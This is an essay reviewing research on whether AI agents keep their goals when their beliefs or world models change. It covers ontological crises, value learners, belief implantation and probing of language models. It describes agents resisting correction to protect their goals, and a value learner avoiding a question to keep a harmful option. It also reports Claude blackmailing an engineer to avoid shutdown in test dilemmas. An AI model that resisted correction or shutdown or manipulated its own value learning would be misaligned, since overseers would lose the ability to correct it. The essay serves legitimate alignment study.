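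Byrnes regards the conclusion as a strong default, not a certainty, because an agent can have other desires that favour change. People worry about brainwashing, and some radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative. Yet many people are glad that their desires have changed over the decades and think they have grown wiser, though cynics might say they are making the best of something they couldn't avoid. Still, a desire to become wiser, or to accept correction, could outweigh the loss in step 6. The robot that wants to do whatever the engineer intended has no reason to resist when she corrects the address, though it might resist a change that made it stop caring what she intended.

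Step 5 can also fail, because an agent may want to prevent a change but be unable to. Step 1 is harder to avoid. An agent with no desires about the future would have no reason to protect its desires from change, but Byrnes thinks it would also be too ineffective to be very useful.

The argument applies to bad goals as well as good ones. An agent that becomes able to protect itself will keep whatever goals it has at that point, and these may depend on the order of its training or even on the random numbers used to initialize it. If the robot already prefers the spare camera, it has the same reason to resist the engineer's correction as a well-meaning robot has to resist corruption.

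### When it pays to be stubborn

People often hold on to goals without reasoning about their future selves. They finish races on injured legs and stay in a slow queue when the next one is moving. Psychologists usually treat this as a bias, and it does tend to worsen people's results in laboratory tasks. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025) argue that this persistence often makes sense over a lifetime.

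Holton and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals and learned the costs only afterwards. They tended to stick with their choice, although they had not yet put anything into it. The usual explanation for such persistence, that people hate to waste what they have already invested, does not fit this result.

Stubbornness saves thought. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagne can spend the day getting the ingredients and ignore every other recipe. Stubbornness also makes it easier to work with others, since a housemate can pick up the pasta. And it protects against temptation. People often prefer a larger, later reward while both are distant, then switch to the smaller one when it is close, but a cook who has settled on lasagne may walk past the takeaway without noticing it.

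Goals can also motivate an agent when its real reason for acting is too abstract to guide each step. Holton and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. People take up a sport for exercise or company, but once a game has started they want to win. Scoring is easier to aim at than health. But they may keep playing when the game no longer does them any good.

None of this supports a goal that no belief can change. Most of the goals in these examples are instrumental, like the lasagne, and serve background values. People also keep monitoring their current goal. In one experiment that Holton and colleagues describe, participants worked towards a goal they had chosen while its value and the values of the alternatives varied. As they progressed, they increasingly ignored news about the alternatives but still responded when their own goal lost value. A robot built this way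 would notice that the bridge was out or the parcel had burned, but might overlook a more urgent parcel at the depot.

Holton and colleagues infer that commitment should be strongest when there are many alternatives, information is hard to get, temptation is likely, or the purpose behind the goal is abstract. For example, people should be more committed to climbing a mountain than to getting lunch. The researchers leave it to future experiments to test whether people adjust their commitment this way.

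## When the new world model lacks the terms of the goal

An agent that never revises its goal can still lose it, because its world model may stop using the terms in which the goal was written. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its ontology, the set of states or entities its world model uses to describe the world, consists of atoms, and its programmers have defined temperature by how atoms move. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The symbols that state the goal are unchanged, but the agent cannot use the new model to work out which outcomes meet the goal.

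De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. Even an agent with frozen desires can't plan towards its goal until it has resolved the crisis.

People go through something similar. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, imagines a devout Christian who helps the poor and goes to church because of what she reads in the Bible, then stops believing in God. She may still want to help the poor, and connect that goal to a belief in the common good. To do this, she has to work out what the old goal means in her new picture of the world.

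### A map from the new ontology to the old

De Blanc proposes translating the goal. The old utility function, v, gives a value to every state in the old ontology. If a map, φ, matches each state in the new ontology with one in the old, the agent can value a new state by looking up the value of its old counterpart. The map runs from new to old because the agent needs values for the new states, and v is defined only for the old ones.

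A new state may have no single counterpart, so φ gives probabilities. The value of a new state s is an average over the old states o:

new value of s = Σ φ(o | s) × v(o)

De Blanc works only with finite state models. Each has a list of hidden states, a table for each action giving the chances of moving from one state to another, and a table giving the chance of each observation in each state. The possible actions and observations depend on the agent's body, so they are the same in the old and new models.

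Many maps are possible, and the labels on the states are no guide to which is right. De Blanc wants a map that depends only on the structure of the two models. If they have the same structure under different names, φ should match their states one to one, and if they have nearly the same structure, it should nearly do so. To find such a map he adds a second one, φ⁻¹, that runs from old to new, and tests how well each model can simulate the other:

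1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old one with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action will lead to.
3. Translate the result back with φ⁻¹.
4. Compare it with the new model's own prediction.

He runs the same test in the other direction, starting from the old model. He also wants a state and its translation to lead to the same observations.

The comparisons use Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution, Q, stands in for another, P:

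D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P is a model's own prediction and Q is the prediction made through the translation. If they agree, the divergence is 0. If the new model gives a result a probability of 1 and the translation gives it 0.5, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the translation gives it 0.01, the divergence is about 4.6. The divergence is infinite if the translation rules out any result to which the model gives a nonzero probability. De Blanc adds up the divergences over all states and actions, in both directions, and looks for the pair of maps with the lowest total.

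### Four places that turn out to be five

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which is worth 1, and every other place is worth 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

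The second and third columns below show the best map de Blanc found and the values that follow from it. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, in which the four old places are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| New place | Old counterpart | Value, if only the right end counts | Value, if further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 | About 1.5 |
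| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The right end keeps all its value because of what the agent sees there. In both models, exactly one place produces the observation "right end". If φ matched new place 4 with the old right end with a probability of just 0.1, the translation would give a 10 per cent chance of seeing the right end from place 4. In the new model, the agent never sees either end from there. This mismatch alone would add about 0.11 to the total, and matching place 5 with anything but the old right end would have a similar effect.

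The agent sees neither end from old place 2 or old place 3, so observation can't determine which of them the middle place corresponds to. The middle place is two steps from each end. Old place 2 is two steps from the right end but only one from the left, and old place 3 is the reverse. Each matches the middle place's distance to one end, so the map divides the middle place about evenly between them.

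No map makes the two corridors match exactly. A step to the right from the middle takes the agent to place 4, but predicting that step with de Blanc's maps would give place 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end about 0.5. De Blanc remarks that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the two ends, but the new middle place is translated back to itself with a probability of only 0.28. These errors do no harm here, because the agent plans with the five-place model and needs φ only for values. It walks to the right end and stays there, which de Blanc thinks is the most plausible thing for it to do.

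### What a structural map can't decide

The corridor is the only case on which de Blanc tested the method. His program searched by hill-climbing: it started from random maps and made small improvements until it could find no more. It stopped at several different solutions, and the map in the table is the best from ten runs. The corridor is so simple that anyone can see this map is sensible. In a large model, an agent whose search stopped at a poor map would take its goal from that map, and the agent and its designers might not notice. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally feasible for large ontologies. He also leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, or if the models are continuous or use time steps of different lengths.

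The method relies on the two models having nearly the same structure, which de Blanc expects because both describe the same reality. Two corridors that differ by one place are similar, but it is much less clear that a world of atoms resembles a world of quantum fields. Evidence for a new theory usually comes with an explanation of why the old one worked, which helps somewhat because that explanation already provides part of a map between the two models.

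Another weakness is that φ has to match every new state with something, even if the old goal was about a thing that never existed. Pärnpuu gives the example of an agent with the goal of locating someone's sister, when that person has no sister. The right response is presumably to stop looking, but a structural map would pick out whichever new states most resemble the old state of having found her. Pärnpuu treats such "warrantless" goals as a separate problem, and argues that "ontology identification" is an umbrella term for several problems. Moving from atoms to subatomic particles changes the model's level of detail, while learning that a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and very insulting in another changes the context but not the level of detail. Pärnpuu doubts that one method could deal with all of these problems.

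Even a good structural match can leave a question of value open. *Ontology identification*, an article on the website LessWrong, describes an agent that wants as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent later learns that atoms have nuclei, and that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two more neutrons than ordinary ones, which makes them heavier but doesn't change the bonds they form. The old goal doesn't settle whether these atoms count as carbon, because the old ontology had no neutrons. De Blanc's method would probably count them, because the predictions about them are almost the same as those about ordinary carbon, but it isn't obvious that similar predictions should decide the question. The article compares this with the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental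 abilities that make up a person.

*What's a good ontology?* (2015) goes further and claims that "in general, changing your ontology is changing your values". Someone who doesn't believe that civil rights exist can't give them priority, and nobody could have wanted to explore other planets before learning that there were any. The second example is weaker, because a person who always wanted to see whatever lay beyond the horizon may only have found a new instance of what she wanted when she learned of other planets. Whether her values changed depends on how general her original goal was, and a designer can choose how general to make an agent's goal.

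### Goals that need no translation

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal over percepts, the inputs that reach the agent through its sensors. The agent may change its mind about what causes its inputs, but the set of possible inputs stays the same. For example, AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every computable explanation of its inputs and tries to maximise the numbers that arrive through a reward channel.

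The main problem with this approach is that the agent can get the right inputs without the world being as its designers want. *Ontology identification* suggests that AIXI, if told to obtain pictures of diamonds, might build a machine that takes over its webcam and shows it such pictures. The delivery robot that preferred the spare camera had the same fault. De Blanc rejects goals defined over percepts because people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings.

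Another option is to make the agent always evaluate everything in its original ontology. The same article tests this on AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI that wants diamonds and can only consider universes made of classical atoms. Its designers know nothing of nuclear or quantum physics. When experiments show quantum effects, the agent has to explain them with atoms, and the simplest explanation is an enormous computer made of atoms that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. Nobody knows what it would do as a result, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

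It wouldn't help to let the agent believe in quantum physics if its utility function still recognised only fundamental atoms. Suppose it gives a probability of one in a billion to the giant computer, and is otherwise sure that it lives in a quantum universe, where every outcome has the same value, c. The expected value of an action A is then

V(A) = 0.999999999 × c + 0.000000001 × (value of A if the computer exists)

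The first term is the same for every action, so the agent's choice depends only on the second, and it acts entirely on a hypothesis that it considers almost certainly false. This design fails because it protects the goal perfectly. De Blanc's method also takes its values from the old ontology, but it first translates the states in the agent's new model into the old terms.

### A goal the agent has still to learn

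The remaining option is to leave the content of the goal open. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes agents that start without knowing their utility function, and a rule for what counts as evidence about it. Their goal is a pointer to something in the world, such as what people want. The robot that aims to do whatever the engineer intended has this kind of goal. However much its beliefs about the engineer's intention change, its goal stays the same because the pointer is fixed.

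Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, writes the rule for choosing an action A as follows, with the symbols slightly simplified:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × Σ P(u is correct | w) × u(w)

The first sum runs over possible worlds w and the second over candidate utility functions u. The agent weights each candidate by how likely it is to be correct, given what is true in w.

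The weights have to depend on the world because an agent that always used its present weights would see no point in learning. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that is bringing you a sandwich and doesn't know whether you are at home or at work. It can find out with a little effort. While it gives equal weight to wanting to go to each place, both trips are equally good by its present values, so the information seems useless. It will make the effort to find out only if it judges each trip by the values it will have afterwards.

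But an agent that can foresee its future values can also steer them, which is the main failure of goals as pointers. In Armstrong's example, adapted from a comedy sketch, an agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two utility functions, one that counts cakes baked and one that counts people killed. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask which function is right before it acts, and it has worked out that the answer would be "cake".

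- If it asks, it will become certain that only cake matters and will bake one. The value of asking is 1 × 1 = 1.
- If it doesn't ask, it will still be undecided and will cause three deaths. The value of not asking is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

So the agent doesn't ask, and three people die. If its options had instead been to make three cakes or cause one death, it would have given up something to get the answer.

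The agent's mistake is that it knows what it would learn but hasn't updated its beliefs to match. An ordinary Bayesian who knows that tomorrow's evidence will favour rain already expects rain today. Armstrong therefore requires that no action can change the agent's expectation of how probable each utility function will be. This isn't enough when the agent can make three of one thing but only one of the other, will find out which is easier to make before it acts, and knows that if it asks, it will be told that the right thing is the harder one. Its expectation for each utility function stays at 0.5 whatever it does, but asking is still worth 1 and not asking 1.5, as before. Armstrong's final condition is that no action can change the expectation given any further fact, such as that cakes are easy to make.

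This solves the problem in theory, for agents that hold exact probabilities over utility functions. *Value learners & wireheading* argues that value learners behave badly once designers approximate them, as they would have to in any real system. For example, an agent that looks only a few steps ahead may try to restrict its later self, because that later self will be looking at a different stretch of the future. The post proposes testing any such design by asking whether the agent would press a magic button that rewrites human brains. An agent that learns its values from people's answers might well press it if the new brains gave answers that were easier to satisfy.

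A pointer also contains terms that the new world model may lack. If the agent is unsure how to carry its goal over into a new ontology, it could ask its programmers, but *ontology identification* points out that it must first find them. An agent that learned to recognise programmers as things made of carbon atoms may fail to find them once its world model contains only quantum fields. A pointer therefore reduces the problem without removing it, because the agent must still translate "programmer" or "person" before it can ask about the rest.

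### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

Translation would be much easier if all capable learners ended up with the same concepts. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a version of the diamond article on another site, separates two difficulties. We may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or we may know exactly but be unable to find them in the agent's model. Shared concepts would help with the second difficulty, because designers could look for "diamond" in the agent's model after each major change and reattach the goal to it.

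Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a condition under which a concept is certain to carry over from one world model to another. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two chunks of a gas but explain them with different hidden variables. Each variable accounts for everything the chunks have in common, so once you know it, knowing one chunk doesn't help you predict the other. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be something you can work out from Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if you can also work hers out from either chunk alone.

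To prove this, suppose Bob uses a complete description of the first chunk as his variable, which he can do because it accounts for whatever the chunks share. The first chunk alone must then determine Alice's variable, and by the same reasoning, so must the second. Conversely, if each chunk alone determines her variable, the chunks share it, so Bob's variable must contain it.

Temperature approximately meets these conditions. It can be measured from any moderately large chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, distant chunks are nearly independent. So de Blanc's agent may be better off than his example suggests. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about the gas and explains what distant chunks share, the model must contain information about temperature, whether or not it mentions atoms. But the theorem doesn't show where in the model that information is. It also covers only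 some goals, because many sets of observations have no variable that meets both conditions, and a designer can't assume that "what the customer would want" meets them as well as temperature does.

Experiments with small networks show that accurate predictions do not determine a model's ontology. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits very accurately. When they trained it further to predict gravitational forces, it produced nonsensical laws that differed from one set of data to another. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) got a network to compute forces by changing how it received its data, especially how many past positions it received. The network fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, when given a long stretch of past positions, and computed forces, as Newton did, when given only the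 last few. A goal about gravitational force would have had something to refer to in the network that computed forces, but possibly nothing in the one that fitted ellipses.

More varied data seem to narrow the choice of theories. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained many copies of a network on mechanics problems from different random starting points. When the researchers added more physical systems, the copies tended towards the same theory, though they sometimes split into groups with different theories.

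For large models, the best-known claim is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It says that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the evidence was an artifact of how researchers measured similarity. Wide networks can score as similar by chance, and deep networks have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the score of the best match that researchers report. Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling the pairing of inputs between models. After they corrected for it, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Inputs still had similar nearest neighbours across models, but the distances between them did not match.

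Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers, so convergence in overall structure is still an open question. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives a reason for caution about any raw score. On one common measure, untrained language models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the similarity must come from their shared design. The trained models agreed mainly in how they processed their input, and much less in the later processing that produces a response. Agreement in that later processing would be more useful for a goal, because a goal has to guide action.

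The most practical test is whether one system can use another's representations. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models on the same simulated tasks using different vision systems. They then joined the first three layers of one model to the last three of another, with a small trained adapter between them. The best combination reached its target 90 per cent of the time in a maze and 62 per cent of the time in a harder task with a wall, where another combination failed every time. World models built on an older type of vision network never came to resemble the rest. The results show that knowledge of how the world works can pass between some models. They don't test whether a goal stated in one model's terms would survive the move, because the planner received its goal as a picture, which the vision system encoded afresh.

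Designers would also need a reliable way to find the concept. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that many features fail to reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The features that do reappear carry most of the useful information, and even the unstable ones reflect groups of directions that recur. Attaching a goal to a recurring group of directions would therefore be safer than attaching it to a single feature.

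Agreement about neighbours is the best-supported kind of convergence, but it would not settle the case of carbon-14. Even if every model placed carbon-14 right beside ordinary carbon, an agent that wanted diamonds would still have to decide whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count.

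## Whether language models store goals apart from beliefs

Attaching a goal to part of a network's activity is easier if the network stores its goals in a particular place. The delivery robot stores its goal separately because its designers gave the value of 10 its own file. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no part that its designers set aside for goals.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how a language model works. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, revises the list over many layers using earlier tokens, and then gives a probability to every possible next token. In the first phase of training, the model predicts existing text, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts its weights (the numbers stored in the network) to make the actual next token more probable. In the second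 phase, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and further training makes highly rated responses more likely.

Training on text and training on ratings generally adjust the same weights, so a newspaper article about a closed bridge and a high rating for a helpful answer may change the same weight. The ratings aren't a separate store of goals in the model either, because developers compute them outside it and stop using them when training ends.

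The psychological accounts don't carry over directly to language models. Encapsulation requires a system with a boundary, and Byrnes's model of the brain requires separate algorithms for updating the world model and desires, but gradient descent doesn't distinguish between the two. Still, shared weights don't prove that goals and beliefs are mixed together, because training might separate them without anyone designing it to.

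A language model could also represent a goal in either of two places. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish lasting representations in the weights from temporary ones in the activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text. A general tendency to be helpful would be in the weights. A goal that a user types into the prompt, such as getting a parcel to Mill Lane, exists only in the activations, alongside whatever the prompt says about the bridge, and has to persist there for the rest of the task.

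### Whether a language model wants anything

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a desire. Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains what it does. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor, also require the system to have internal states that represent what it believes and desires and that help produce its behaviour in the right way.

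Goldstein and Levinstein's case that language models have desires rests mostly on behaviour. Coding agents, which are language models with access to tools such as code editors, split a large job into subgoals, write the code, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent wants to satisfy the user's request. Some evidence also comes from games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. After playing the second role, an early version of ChatGPT made higher offers in the first, though a later version didn't change its offers.

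Goldstein and Levinstein also list reasons for doubt. A bare language model can only produce text. Its goals come from a user's prompt, and it starts each session with no memory of the last one. Its behaviour reflects pretraining, fine-tuning, and instructions from the developer and the user, with no clear priority among them, so its apparent goals may be a patchwork.

The objection that language models only produce text is the easiest to answer, since some models now control robot arms, and a person who could act only by typing would still have desires. The objection that a model's goal comes from a prompt doesn't seem strong either, since an engineer can type in a robot's goal too. The objection that a model's priorities are an unsettled patchwork is more worrying, because such a system may have no goal to protect.

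They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. If you reword a question slightly, a language model may behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its actions as means to a single goal. They suggest two replies. One is that each session creates a new agent with its own desires, so the agent playing chess with you has no interest in the poem another one wrote yesterday. The other is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies all the different outputs.

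These replies have different consequences for insulation. If each session creates a new agent, its goal only has to last until the session ends, and no goal carries over for training to protect. If every session serves the goal of pleasing the user, a new prompt gives the model information about what would please the user, and its behaviour changes because its beliefs have changed. The model would then resemble the robot that wants to do whatever the engineer intended.

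Survey data give the second reply a little support. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with answers from about 95,000 people. The models' answers shifted with small changes of wording but stayed around a stable centre. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the population of any country in the survey. But a stable pattern of answers about values isn't the same as a goal that selects actions. Some of the evidence for what Zhang and colleagues call "rigidity" also comes from an emoji-prediction task in which models kept giving the same wrong answer, which looks more like a persistent error than a value.

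Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models store goals apart from beliefs. They think representationalists will find this question easier to settle, because researchers can inspect every number inside a language model.

### What probes found in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of inspection in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map and asked it to move one square at a time to a marked goal square. The maps ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes. The model could always see the whole map.

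To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. Each probe received the coordinates of one square and activations from just before or just after the model's written reasoning. It then predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

A nonlinear probe classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. On 11 by 11 maps, it classified 75.7 per cent correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe identified 83 to 99 per cent of goal squares, depending on map size, but it often labelled neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its top prediction was less than two steps from the goal on average, even on the largest maps.

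Reasoning changed what the researchers could decode. To study plans, they trained a second kind of decoder to predict the model's next ten moves.

| What the decoder had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of each square | 75% | 60% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower |

The goal's location was among the information that became harder to recover. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings towards choosing its next action. A probe used to monitor a goal may therefore fail to detect it just when the model is about to act.

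The model's mistakes help distinguish its beliefs from its goals. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the map the probe decoded. In those cases the model resembled Levine's pizza drone, which has the right goal and a faulty map. But the decoded maps were imperfect, and 82.5 per cent of all moves were optimal on them, compared with about 87 per cent on the real maps. Arghal and colleagues think the figure was lower because they reduced a blurred goal to a single square.

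The probes found information about the map and a possible place where the model stores it, but the researchers could not establish that this information caused the model's moves. They tested this with activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a different input, here a map with the agent or the goal in another place. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes had read the map did not change the model's choices. The choices changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and then only at the tokens of the map itself or at the token just before the answer.

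Even a successful patch would have shown less about goals than it seems to, because the probes decoded a belief about the map: where the goal square was. This is like the robot's belief about where Mill Lane is. A model that had to avoid the square would need to represent its location just as much. To find the goal itself, researchers could prompt the model to reach the square and then to avoid it, on the same map, and compare the activations.

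One behavioural result suggests that the goal in the prompt isn't the only influence on the model's actions. The model always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the way. With no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, an instrumental goal influenced the model even though it lacked the belief that would justify that goal.

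### Implanting a belief by training

In a language model, researchers can change a belief by the same process that may have created its goals, and then look for side effects. Synthetic document finetuning does this with generated texts that take a claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, carried it out in three steps:

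1. They described a world in which the claim was true, in several paragraphs, with supporting details and consequences.
2. They had a language model write a wide range of documents from that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks.
3. They trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a golfer's refusal to join a new league, and others were absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

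They compared this method with two others: stating the claim persuasively in the prompt, and directly editing the network components associated with it. Prompted models used the claim in related tasks but tended to abandon it when challenged. Direct edits did poorly throughout. Models trained on documents used the claim in tasks that never mentioned it, and mostly defended it when another model argued against it for four turns. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for up to 1,200 tokens made hardly any difference.

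Implanted beliefs in absurd claims were less robust. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. The researchers trained linear probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

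One of the false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and one of the tasks was to write software for a smart oven. A model that sets the oven to 450°F will burn the cake, but it still appears to be trying to help the user bake one. Like the robot after a false report about the bridge, it seems to have a new belief and its old goal. However, Slocum and colleagues measured only beliefs, and they say they did not try to implant normative ones, such as a belief about what is good.

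A language model can also act on a claim without believing it, because it is trying to do what the prompt's writer seems to want. In that case the prompt has changed the model's aim but not its belief. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, ran into this problem when they trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing the fact. They wanted a single model that would believe any new fact in the tag without further training.

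A response counted as showing belief if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the rate of such responses was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model sometimes acted on a tagged fact too, but it almost always cited the tag as the source. The trained models' beliefs were weaker under challenge than those produced by ordinary synthetic document finetuning.

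Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the rate further, but they acknowledge that it might only have taught the model not to mention the fact's source. They therefore checked the model's activations for signs of words such as "false" and "wrong". These signs were common when the original model processed a false fact and nearly absent in the trained model, which is some evidence that the trained model really believed the fact. For facts about the model's own situation, though, they measured only behaviour, and they decline to say that the model believed them.

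Implanting one belief can also disturb others. Models that Sutradhar and Roger trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real entities, such as rivers, from fictional ones, though their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. If training on one claim can have this effect, it might also affect a goal.

### Believing oneself incapable

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found effects closer to a model's goals. They borrowed the idea from cognitive therapy that a person's reactions to everyday events express a few core beliefs about the self. For each of six such beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites), they trained models on about 343 short reactions to events such as a late bus. The reactions almost never named the belief.

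The researchers tested ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on a questionnaire about 96 situations. Each question offered six replies, one for each belief. After training, the models chose the trained belief more often on kinds of question that the training had not covered, up 14 to 24 percentage points from 16.7 per cent. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect.

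The beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer, models trained to believe they were incapable said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to believe they were capable. Without that option, both versions answered about the same number of questions correctly, so the training had not destroyed the knowledge. Models trained to believe they were worthless were less likely to state a need of their own.

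Whether any of this involves a changed goal is unclear. Suppose a model values a correct answer at 1, a wrong one at −1 and "I don't know" at 0. If it gives itself a 0.7 chance of being right, answering is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so it answers. Training could make it abstain in two ways:

- It could lower the model's confidence to 0.4. Answering is then worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.
- It could leave the confidence at 0.7 but make a mistake three times as bad. Answering is then worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

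The model could say "I don't know" because the training changed its beliefs or because it changed what the model values. Wu and colleagues' theory concerns beliefs, and believing oneself incapable does seem likely to lower confidence. But therapists also see patients who come to dread failure, and the training might have instilled something like that too.

Refusals held steady, with the models refusing 94 to 100 per cent of harmful requests whatever belief the researchers had instilled. The models also gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1 per cent of a set of open questions, compared with 8.9 to 17.4 per cent for models with emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly in many others. Instilling the beliefs therefore didn't cause this kind of broad change in conduct.

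That is evidence that belief training doesn't have to change everything at once. It is weaker evidence for a goal insulated from beliefs, because believing it is incapable gives a model no reason to help with a crime. A goal resists revision only if it survives beliefs that bear on it. Refusal may also not express a goal, since it could be closer to a reflex. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, note that models vary widely in whether they reason about a request before refusing it or just respond to a trigger.

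### Learning how AIs behave

The clearest sign that beliefs and goals are hard to separate comes from training on documents about AIs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They suspected that Claude was treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and doing what it had learned to expect of AIs in stories. Consistent with this, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

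To change that expectation, the researchers generated fictional stories in which AIs behaved admirably and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. After they trained a model on this material and then on a general set of conversations, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

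A story about how AIs behave gives an agent information about the world. An agent with a goal separate from its beliefs could learn that most AIs are honest and carry on blackmailing, as a burglar can learn that most people don't steal and carry on stealing. But if a language model's conduct depends partly on its prediction of what an AI would do, a new belief about AIs also influences its choices, so at least one of its beliefs works as a goal. This is close to self-predictive accounts of agency, in which an agent does whatever it firmly expects itself to do.

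But besides making predictions, the documents discussed values and gave reasons, so the model may have learned what is worth doing as well as what AIs tend to do. Kutasov and colleagues think the reasons matter a great deal, and their other experiments support this. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and averaged its rate of misbehaviour over three dilemmas.

| Training material | Misbehaviour |
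|---|---|
| None of the following | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| The same, with replies that explain the AI's values | About 3% |
| A larger set of such replies (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

The advice was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave an opinion. Training on the advice still worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas similar to the test. It also led to better results on a broader automated audit, whereas training on the similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on audits of other situations.

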